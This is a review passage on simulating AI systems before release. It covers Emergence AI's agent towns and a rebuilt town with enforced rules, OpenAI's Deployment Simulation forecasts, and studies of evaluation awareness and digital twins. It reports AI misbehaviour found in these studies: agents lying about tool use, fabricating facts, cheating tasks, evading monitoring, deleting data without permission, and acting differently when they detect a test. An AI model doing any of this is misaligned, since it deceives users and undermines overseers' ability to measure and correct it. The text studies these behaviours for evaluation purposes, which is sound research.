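Akkil and colleagues call the changes between columns "normative drift" and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of those around it. They attribute Grok's tenfold fall to the more peaceful majority in the mixed town. But Grok's roles also differed between the two towns. In the all-Grok town, it played all ten characters, including Anchor, a mediator instructed to create conflict. In the mixed town, it played only three, and Gemini played Anchor.

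The characters' roles can't explain all of the difference in rule-breaking between models, because Kade, the risk researcher, broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude. A fairer test of drift would compare Anvil, Blackbox and Genome in the mixed town with the same three characters in the Grok town, which the published logs should make possible.

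The evidence that Claude changed comes from a single episode involving Kade, one of the two Claude agents. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, along with the library. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed none.

In the Claude town, Kade had committed no violations in 1,826 actions. Even if Kade had broken the rules at the same low rate there, there was about a one-in-four chance of seeing no violations in that many actions. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Another possibility is that Kade may always have been disposed to retaliate against an arsonist, but would behave peacefully in a town without one. Either explanation is a reason for a company to test an agent alongside other companies' agents before releasing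 it among them.

Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, and the paper suggests that the population may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given in Emergence AI's summary, is that seven of the ten agents had died. One of them, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

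The remaining agents tried to add a newcomer called Lux. Their proposal passed, the administrator marked it as implemented, and Kade and Lovely published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared. Lovely also built a brick monument to the dead and published a statistical analysis of 2,110 actions, with four predictions to be scored later. Akkil and colleagues point out that short tests would miss this kind of constructive behaviour as well as the crimes.

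Credits were also very unequally divided among the three survivors. The Gini coefficient was 0.59, compared with 0.48 in the Claude town, but its maximum under the usual formula is only 0.67 for three agents, compared with 0.90 for ten. With a coefficient of 0.59, one of the three must have held about 90% of the credits.

### Does the model explain the society?

Much of the press coverage treated the results as a ranking of models, as in the headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). Akkil and colleagues explicitly reject this reading. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and describe their findings as illustrations of what the platform can reveal.

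The paper is less careful when it defines the crime indicator. It says that a high count under identical rules shows that the tendency towards coercion comes from the model rather than the environment. This doesn't follow. Running two models under identical rules can show that they differ in *this* environment, but the crimes may still depend on both the model and the environment. In *The World that deleted itself*, reamby similarly objects that the results are also findings about a particular world with a particular definition of success.

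This environment gave the models contradictory advice. It listed punching as a way to gain influence but also called it a crime, and it attached no penalty. Whether a model punches people may therefore depend on which part of the advice it follows. Knowing how a model resolves such conflicts is useful, but it's different from knowing how violent the model would be in a workplace where nobody had suggested violence.

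Emergence AI deliberately left out penalties to see whether agents would follow shared rules without enforcement. The results therefore provide little evidence about a society with working courts.

Differences in ability may also look like differences in goals. An agent that forgets to recharge may have the goal of surviving but be bad at pursuing it. Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models because running ten agents for 15 days is expensive. They describe the four models as matched by cost tier, but Sonnet is the middle of Anthropic's range, "Flash" and "mini" are names for small, cheap models, and the version of Grok they used lacked extended reasoning. They acknowledge that death rates could have been quite different with each company's best model.

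Some of the differences between towns may also be due to chance. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, but they report only one representative run per town and don't say how much the runs varied. Hyland-Wood and colleagues later ran three copies of a rebuilt Grok town under identical rules, and the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33. The gap between no crimes and 683 is probably too large to be chance if the pattern was consistent across runs. Smaller differences, such as 18 deceptions against 12, could easily be chance.

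One character can also shape a whole society of only ten agents, as Flora did. Larger groups may behave differently from small ones. City St George's, University of London, describes an experiment in which groups of two to a million language-model agents had to settle on a shared word. Interaction could lead a group away from what its members would choose individually, depending on the model and the choice.

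The agents may also have treated the town as a game. They received character names, a hint that there were "many secrets to uncover" and a tool for setting fire to buildings. Hyland-Wood and colleagues regard crimes in their own version as moves in a game, so they don't count them as failures of the model. Good behaviour is hard to interpret too, since a model that notices it is being tested may behave better than usual.

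Finally, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and dispositions can change a lot between generations. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite replays of a cybersecurity test in which one Claude model had attacked a real target. That model began the attack in 83% of the replays, while newer Claude models did so in 0% to 13%.

Emergence AI ran a second experiment in September 2026, with seven towns over 16 days, this time adding shocks such as phishing attacks and false information. *AI模拟实验现失控行为* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that agents in one scenario accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

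### A rebuilt town with enforced rules

Hyland-Wood and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if somebody enforced the town's rules. They rebuilt the town from the released prompts, constitution and logs because Emergence AI hadn't published its simulation engine. Their version has the same ten characters but only 39 tools. It runs for two or three simulated days, and energy falls five times as fast. A newer Grok model runs every agent because the original model is no longer available.

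They adjusted the rebuilt town until its agents turned violent, as the original Grok agents had. Because of this calibration, the resemblance doesn't independently confirm the original result. The useful comparisons are between different versions of the rebuilt town.

One study compared four responses to crime, with five runs of each. In two versions, victims or witnesses could report a crime, and a proven report led to a penalty. Proof was uncertain in one, with probabilities based on Australian crime statistics, and certain in the other, because the software kept a signed record of every action. In the strictest version, the software blocked crimes.

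| Response to crime | Total crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 39 |
| Penalty, uncertain proof | 267 | 18 |
| Penalty, certain proof | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses crimes | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is by design. More surprisingly, the two rows above it show that total crime was higher with penalties than without them. Anchor was responsible for the whole increase, while the other nine agents committed fewer crimes. Agents also rarely reported crimes, since they had to walk to the police station to do so.

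The researchers therefore ran another study in which agents could file reports from anywhere, and agents reported about a third of crimes. In four of five pairs of runs, the run in which proof was certain had fewer crimes. Those runs had 118 crimes in total, compared with 154 in the others. But the prompts also told agents how likely proof was, so the warning may have reduced crime rather than the proof itself.

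Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties and kept committing crimes. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions may not change an agent whose instructions reward conflict.

That conclusion may be too broad, because the paper's own figures show that agents still gained influence from crime on average. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. Even if every report were proven, agents would have to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain, and they reported about 33%. It is unknown whether a larger penalty would have stopped Anchor, but its reasoning treated reports as more conflict rather than as a loss of influence, which suggests that it might not have.

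Preventing crime didn't guarantee survival either. In the first study, one of the three towns where the software blocked all crimes still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. The researchers then changed the economy so that agents with credits recharged automatically at zero energy. In the next study, all five towns with strict prevention remained stable. Both studies used the same model, so a rule about recharging may account for much of a model's apparent inability to sustain a society.

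The last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the platform. The platform prevented all crime when that organisation was honest, but when it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agent Anchor and punished innocent agents 55 times on false reports. The agents didn't compensate for the cheating, and none proposed expelling any of the organisation's agents. A shared record that every organisation checked for itself prevented both the crimes and the wrongful punishments.

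Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and all three designed the rules that run on it, so they have an interest in its success. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published all 79 main runs. Their agents had no way to attack the protocol. The protocol also can't stop agents from lying to one another, which was the main problem in the Claude town.

The character Anchor offers the best clue to whether the model or the institutions produced the original outcomes. It had the same conflict-seeking instructions in every town, but it committed no crimes when it ran on Claude and three when it ran on Gemini in the mixed town. On the newer Grok model, it committed about 90% of the crimes in the study with four responses. The violence therefore came from combining those instructions with the Grok model in a town that allowed it. The instructions alone didn't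 produce it, and neither did the Grok model alone, since the other nine characters were mostly peaceful.

An earlier experiment suggests that the situation can matter more than the model. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) tested whether societies of language-model agents could share a resource without exhausting it. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the societies collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of 15 models and three scenarios, whereas in Emergence World the outcome varied widely from model to model.

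Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested only Grok, so they can't say how much enforcement would change a town run by another model. They recommend repeating their studies with models that were peaceful in the original experiment and with more than one character who has a motive to commit crimes.

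## OpenAI's Deployment Simulation: forecasts checked after release

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation puts a new model into records of real ChatGPT conversations to forecast its behaviour, then checks the forecasts against what the model does after release. The Emergence World researchers also changed the model and kept the town the same, but they had no real town to compare with their results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in June 2026, explains OpenAI's method and reports how well it performed.

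The method is a form of replay. The model's trained dispositions change, along with its abilities, while the conversations stay the same.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The candidate model, which the company has not yet released, writes the next reply.
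3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers fix grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another model uses them to count how often it occurs. This frequency is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two frequencies.

Suppose a user asked the old model for train times, got an answer, and then asked for an earlier train. The replay keeps these three messages, and the candidate model answers the last one. If it claims to have searched a timetable but didn't, the grader counts this as a lie about tool use.

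Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The researchers left out business customers and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven are harmful content or unsafe advice, such as expressing hate or encouraging emotional reliance on the model. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing facts.

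The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their forecasts before they looked at the outcomes.

### Multiplicative error

The study measures how far a forecast is from the actual rate with

error = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

A perfect forecast has a multiplicative error of 1. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. Subtracting the actual rate from the forecast would hide large mistakes about rare behaviours. Forecasts of 110 for a rate of 100 and 11 for a rate of 1 are both wrong by 10, but their multiplicative errors are 1.1 and 11.

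The ratio doesn't work if a sample contains no cases, so the researchers add half a case to every count. No cases in 100,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5.

### Will a behaviour become more or less common?

Williams and colleagues compared their method with OpenAI's older "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so there were 27 changes to predict over three releases.

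In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%) and the older prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the older prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where they predicted no change because no model failed any of the prompts. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance: the replay was right 8 times and the older prompts 9 times.

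Before release, a developer has only the forecasts and can't know which changes will turn out to be large. Going by the published rates, the replay predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is about 83%, which is lower than 92% but still useful.

Forecast and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. Much of this is because common behaviours stay common from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the forecasts, and assuming no change since GPT-5.2 would have given 0.87.

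### The failure to beat "no change"

The results did not support the researchers' registered hypothesis that their forecasts would be more accurate than that assumption. The table shows rates for seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
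| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The forecast for its rate was 21 times too low. Calculator hacking and encouraging emotional reliance both became more than twice as common as in the old model, though the forecasts were for both to fall.

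The registered test scores each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases, so common behaviours count more. The replay scored better than the "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking is one reason, but even without it the published scores are slightly better for "no change", mainly because of fabricated facts.

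Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, and that a bias in their simulation reduces its accuracy most in those cases. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change for 8.

The replay estimated rates more accurately than the older prompts for six of nine behaviours. But the older prompts weren't designed to estimate rates. To get estimates from them, the researchers fitted a line for each behaviour using data from only three earlier models.

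The researchers first preregistered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but these did not significantly beat either alternative. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new forecasts beat the older prompts (p = 0.006), but the team later found a mistake that had put the older prompts at a disadvantage, and correcting it weakened the evidence (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues disclose all this and no longer treat the result as confirmatory.

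### Unrealistic simulation or changed conversations?

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did with earlier models. To separate these causes, the researchers ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. Any difference between this replay and the actual rate must come from the simulation or from chance. The difference between this replay and the earlier one shows the effect of the change in what people talk about.

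In an invented example, the forecast is 12 cases per 100,000 replies, the second replay gives 20, and the actual rate is 30. Changed conversations account for a factor of 20/12 ≈ 1.67 and simulation error for a factor of 30/20 = 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.5. The two errors can also largely cancel. If the actual rate were 10, the simulation would overstate it by a factor of 2, but the forecast of 12 would still be close.

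For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live service. They have since fixed this mismatch. Tool use is harder to simulate, because a web search today may return different results than it did on the day of the conversation.

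Comparing simulations of the old and new models removes some of the bias. When GPT-5.2 answered the same messages in the simulator, its harassment rate was 37.6, close to the 36.5 forecast for the new model. The replay therefore implied almost no change, even though the forecast was far below GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0. Multiplying that actual rate by the predicted ratio gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 ≈ 54, much closer to the new model's actual rate of 63.4. For the nine kinds of harmful content, this correction would have lowered the median error from about 1.5 to about 1.25, though that is a calculation made in hindsight.

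Changes in what people ask may matter more in future. GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in a similar product, but a major new feature could change users' conversations far more. Even with the same model, misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than between successive releases, partly because OpenAI adjusts the model's instructions. The researchers therefore suggest using the most recent conversations.

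### Rare failures and unreliable graders

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has only a 63% chance of containing at least one case, yet a service that sent 100 million replies a day would produce 500 cases a day. A failure that happens once in ten million replies would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

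Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. That would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not with failures that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that weren't available in the old conversations.

For new kinds of misbehaviour, the study sets a higher threshold of about 2.9 cases per 100,000 replies. At that rate, the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would contain about 20 cases. The researchers assume that their audit finds anything that appears at least ten times, and it found no new misbehaviour. The only new misbehaviour they know of from these releases is calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1 and which their audit of replayed conversations would have found before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the same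 method later badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it.

Checking forecasts after release can't reveal every mistake, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If the grader misses half of all lies, both will be half the true rate, and the forecast will appear accurate.

The graders also read the model's reasoning to detect dishonesty. For example, they count a fabricated fact when the reasoning shows that the model doesn't believe what it tells the user. If a later model hides or skips that reasoning, its measured rate of dishonesty could fall even if it deceives people just as often. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

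### Models that recognise a test

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently in tests, their results can be misleading. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this had already affected the results of some alignment tests.

Replay should make the model less likely to suspect a test, because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They asked separate copies of the model whether each conversation was real or a test, and searched the original model's reasoning for signs of suspicion.

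| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27%, in alignment tests |
| Reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The copies relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some real conversations look like tests too, for instance when users try out the model or ask for help with schoolwork.

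GPT-5.2 was slightly less suspicious in the replay than in real deployment. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious.

In this check, however, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model continues conversations in which another model wrote the earlier replies, and a more capable candidate might detect the switch. The result is good evidence that replay looks realistic to GPT-5.2, but weaker evidence that it will look realistic to later models.

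The effect of recognising a test seems to depend on the model and on the purpose it attributes to the test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, whereas models that behave well only when watched would be expected to do better in tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and a false one shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

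In another experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models to cheat. The sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of one task, but it suggests that a newer model can respond to a clue that has little effect on an older one. Developers would therefore need to repeat the realism check for each release.

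### Simulated tools for coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because they take actions as well as produce text. One task can involve hundreds of steps that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model repeat those steps on live systems could cause the damage the researchers want to forecast.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. This second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to online services.

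To test realism, OpenAI showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time without the extra information, and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. When GPT-5.4 worked in the simulator, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. This is better evidence for the forecasts than a model's failure to tell the two versions apart.

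### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three GPT-5-series models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

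The public conversations are much less useful for predicting behaviour that involves tools or longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found errors about 37 times as large for the six most agent-related behaviours as for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages.

They also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, a tool that generates artificial test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll point out that both methods may simply be measuring general quality, and that the judge may favour OpenAI's models.

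Newer public records of agent sessions could help researchers simulate how agents will behave. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset, and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them and overstating success in about 2%. Zhang measured past behavior, but researchers could replay such sessions with a new model if they could recreate the tools.

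### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, uses conversations with GPT-5.5 to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecasts about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer poor responses on mental health. When GPT-5.5 answered messages from its own conversations, the median error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

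But OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 release that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for that model, so the fifth step failed at the next opportunity. OpenAI could have kept the old grading procedure and run it on the new conversations, which would at least have tested the forecasts by the standard used to make them. It says it will prioritize such checks in future.

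The same report describes a partial check for coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Monitoring of real use inside OpenAI showed a similar increase. However, some of the replayed sessions came from employees already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was not based only on the old model's records.

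### From one reply to a changed user

Like other forms of replay, Deployment Simulation forecasts the model's behaviour but not the user's reaction. If a new model flatters people more, researchers can count the flattering replies in the replay, but they can't tell whether users would start to trust the model too much, ask it different questions or stop consulting their friends. Because each conversation is replayed separately, the method also can't show effects that spread from one person to another.

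In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve forecasts of how often the model misbehaves. Forecasting users' reactions, however, requires simulating the users as well as the model.

In some safety tests, OpenAI already has simulated users hold long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. In the mental health conversations, 18% of GPT-5.5's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 0.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The replay also predicted an improvement, but at much lower rates, from about 0.03% of replies to 0.02%. The simulated users are deliberately difficult, so their conversations can reveal weaknesses but not how often ordinary users will encounter them.

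To forecast ordinary users' reactions, developers would need simulated users calibrated on how real people respond to different replies. They could then test these forecasts the same way they test forecasts of the model's behavior. Before release, they would record how often they expect users to correct the model, follow its advice or come back the next day. After release, they would compare those forecasts, without changing them, with what happened. The forecasts would at least have to be more accurate than assuming that users will behave as they did last month.

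A company could also give the new model to a random group of users first and compare them with users who still have the old one. This would show how people adapt to the new model over weeks, which records of past conversations can't show. Studying effects on society would also require data on how users influence one another and measures from outside the chat, like the surveys of political attitudes in the news feed experiments.

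## Why a simulated outcome may not happen

Of the eight efforts described so far, only OpenAI's forecast what an AI system would do after release and then checked.

| Case | What the researchers varied | Who they simulated | What they measured | Checked against reality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's display | utility function, discount | an AI in a learned model of society | whatever viewers look for | no, nobody has built it |
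| Fernandes and colleagues' population | goal of the AI people adopt | 500 people who follow rules | adoption, wealth, inequality | no |
| AI Economist | planner's definition of welfare | 4 or 10 workers who learn; US states in the pandemic version | equality, productivity, utility | partly: one tax schedule in a short game with people, and the pandemic model on four later months |
| Lending | lender's rule | borrowers based on real credit scores | score changes, approval gaps | no, only the starting data are real |
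| Pricing | instructions and training of the sellers | language-model sellers, customers in a formula | prices, profits | indirectly, through petrol stations with other software |
| News feeds | ranking formula | language-model users | toxicity, ties across parties, use of news | partly: similar changes on real users, mostly with different outcome measures |
| Emergence World | model that runs the residents | ten language-model agents per town | survival, crime, laws, lies | no, it has no real counterpart |
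| Deployment Simulation | model that answers recorded messages | nobody: the messages come from real users | rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour | yes, after release |

### People adapt to new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*, that models fitted to past data do not reliably predict the effects of a new public policy. The patterns in the data come from people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to expire buy sooner, so their response to a temporary credit is a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent one.

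The same thing can happen when a company changes an AI system's goal. Suppose a platform's records show that users find 70% of heavily discussed posts useful. Of these posts, 90% are ordinary, and users find 75% of those useful. The other 10% are deliberate provocations, and users find 25% of those useful. The company sets its feed to promote posts with many comments, and a simulation based on the records predicts that 70% of the promoted posts will be useful. The records were accurate when they were collected, but once people who post notice what the feed promotes, provocations grow to half of the heavily discussed posts and the useful share falls to 50%.

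Modellers can simulate the adaptation too, as Zheng and colleagues did with their taxed workers. The simulation can still be wrong about whatever the modellers hold fixed, such as those workers' inability to hide income. But an explicit list of what people can do is easier to criticise than a statistical pattern, and a tax lawyer could read it and name what is missing.

The critique is also weaker when a change is small or hard to notice. For example, few authors will rewrite their posts because a feed weights comments 2% more heavily.

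### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can also respond to the forecast itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this mathematically. In a standard example, a lender charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default.

With invented numbers, suppose the default rate is

actual rate = 8% + 0.4 × predicted rate

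A lender predicts that 5% of its borrowers will default, but 10% do. It updates its prediction to 10% and raises interest, and 12% default. The next rounds give 12.8% and 13.1%, and the process settles at 13.3%, where the prediction matches the default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, meaning that the prediction is the best one for the data it produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the predictions. In this example, each percentage point added to the prediction raises the default rate by 0.4 points, which meets the condition because it is below 1.

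The lender's model passes any test of accuracy when it predicts a default rate of 13.3%. Yet the lender would have had fewer defaults if it had kept predicting 5%, even though that prediction would have been wrong. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that the system behind it is harmless.

A forecast can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts. OpenAI correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie more often about its use of tools. If the forecast had led the company to fix the fault before release, it would have looked badly wrong, even though that is when it would have been most useful. Forecasters can deal with this by stating the condition, for example "if we release this version unchanged", and by not scoring forecasts that somebody acts on.

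### Two models that fit the same data

A simulation can match all the available records and still be wrong about what a change would do. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who each take out two loans, 600 repay the first and 400 default on it. Of the 600 who repaid, 400 also repay the second loan, as do 200 of the 400 who defaulted. Two models fit these records equally well.

| | Habit model | Sorting model |
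|---|---|---|
| Assumption | everyone starts with a 60% chance of repaying; repaying raises it to 66.7%, defaulting lowers it to 50% | half the people always have an 80% chance, the other half always 40% |
| First loans repaid | 600 | 600 |
| Second loans repaid by people who repaid the first | 400 of 600 | 400 of 600 |
| Second loans repaid by people who defaulted on the first | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 |
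| Second loans repaid if the lender helps everyone to repay the first | 667 | 600 |

In the habit model, helping people with the first loan makes them more reliable, but in the sorting model it has no effect on the second loan. More records of the same kind won't show which model is right, because a modeller can always extend the habit rule to match the sorting model, however many loans the records cover. The lender could find out by helping a random half of its borrowers with the first loan and comparing the two groups' second loans.

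Schelling's board shows that a particular set of rules can produce segregation, but other rules could produce it too. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) describe this limit of agent-based models in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, where they write that such models offer sufficient explanations, not necessary ones. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) provides an example, reporting a gap between how language-model agents behave as a group and how they behave individually. A researcher who checked only the group's cooperation would have missed that gap.

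In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li (2026) compared the answers of 59,508 people in an experiment across 62 countries with answers from three language models simulating the participants. Li scored the simulated answers on how closely they resembled the real ones and how accurately they reproduced the effects of the treatments. The two scores were only weakly correlated. Choosing the model, prompt or population with the most realistic answers could even make the estimated effects less accurate.

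After a release, a company can observe only the outcome of the version it released, not those of the alternatives it simulated. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy fail for this reason. Their argument is too pessimistic about individual outcomes, because a company can give two versions to random groups of users and observe both outcomes, as the news feed experiments did. It does hold for society-wide outcomes, such as the tone of an election, because there is no second society to compare. For these, a modeller can run several rival models and report whether they agree about the change. Agreement between the habit and sorting models would have been some evidence for the change they predicted, but they disagreed, and the disagreement shows which experiment to run.

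### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language-model agents could avoid the Lucas critique if they respond as people would, because they can respond to rules for which no data exist.

The largest test used "digital twins", language models that imitate particular people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article.

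Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.833. The correlation shows whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
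| Only the question | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than random answers would score. Hundreds of personal answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond what details such as age, income and politics provided, although they did help the model rank people. The twins' average answer to a question also differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking ten people. Making a thousand twins does not reduce the error the way asking a thousand people would.

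The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. This matters when an outcome depends on the extremes. Suppose users' annoyance is normally distributed with an average of 50, and users leave a platform if their annoyance exceeds 80. If the standard deviation is 20 among people but 10 among the simulated agents, about 6.7% of people leave but only about 0.13% of agents do, so the simulation predicts about one fiftieth of the departures even though its average is right.

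Digital twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. So a developer who tests a benefits chatbot on digital twins will get less accurate predictions for poorer people, who are more likely to need benefits.

Some of the errors directly concern AI. The twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people they imitated, and saw targeted advertising as less intrusive. They were also more likely to choose what to watch in order to steer future recommendations. Someone who used the twins to compare goals for a recommender would therefore be testing those goals on users who are more tolerant of algorithms than real people and more likely to try to steer them.

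Some simulations, however, have produced results similar to those of experiments on people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites large replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects from published psychology experiments. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), the effects in one simulated experiment correlated at 0.915 with those in an experiment on 120 people.

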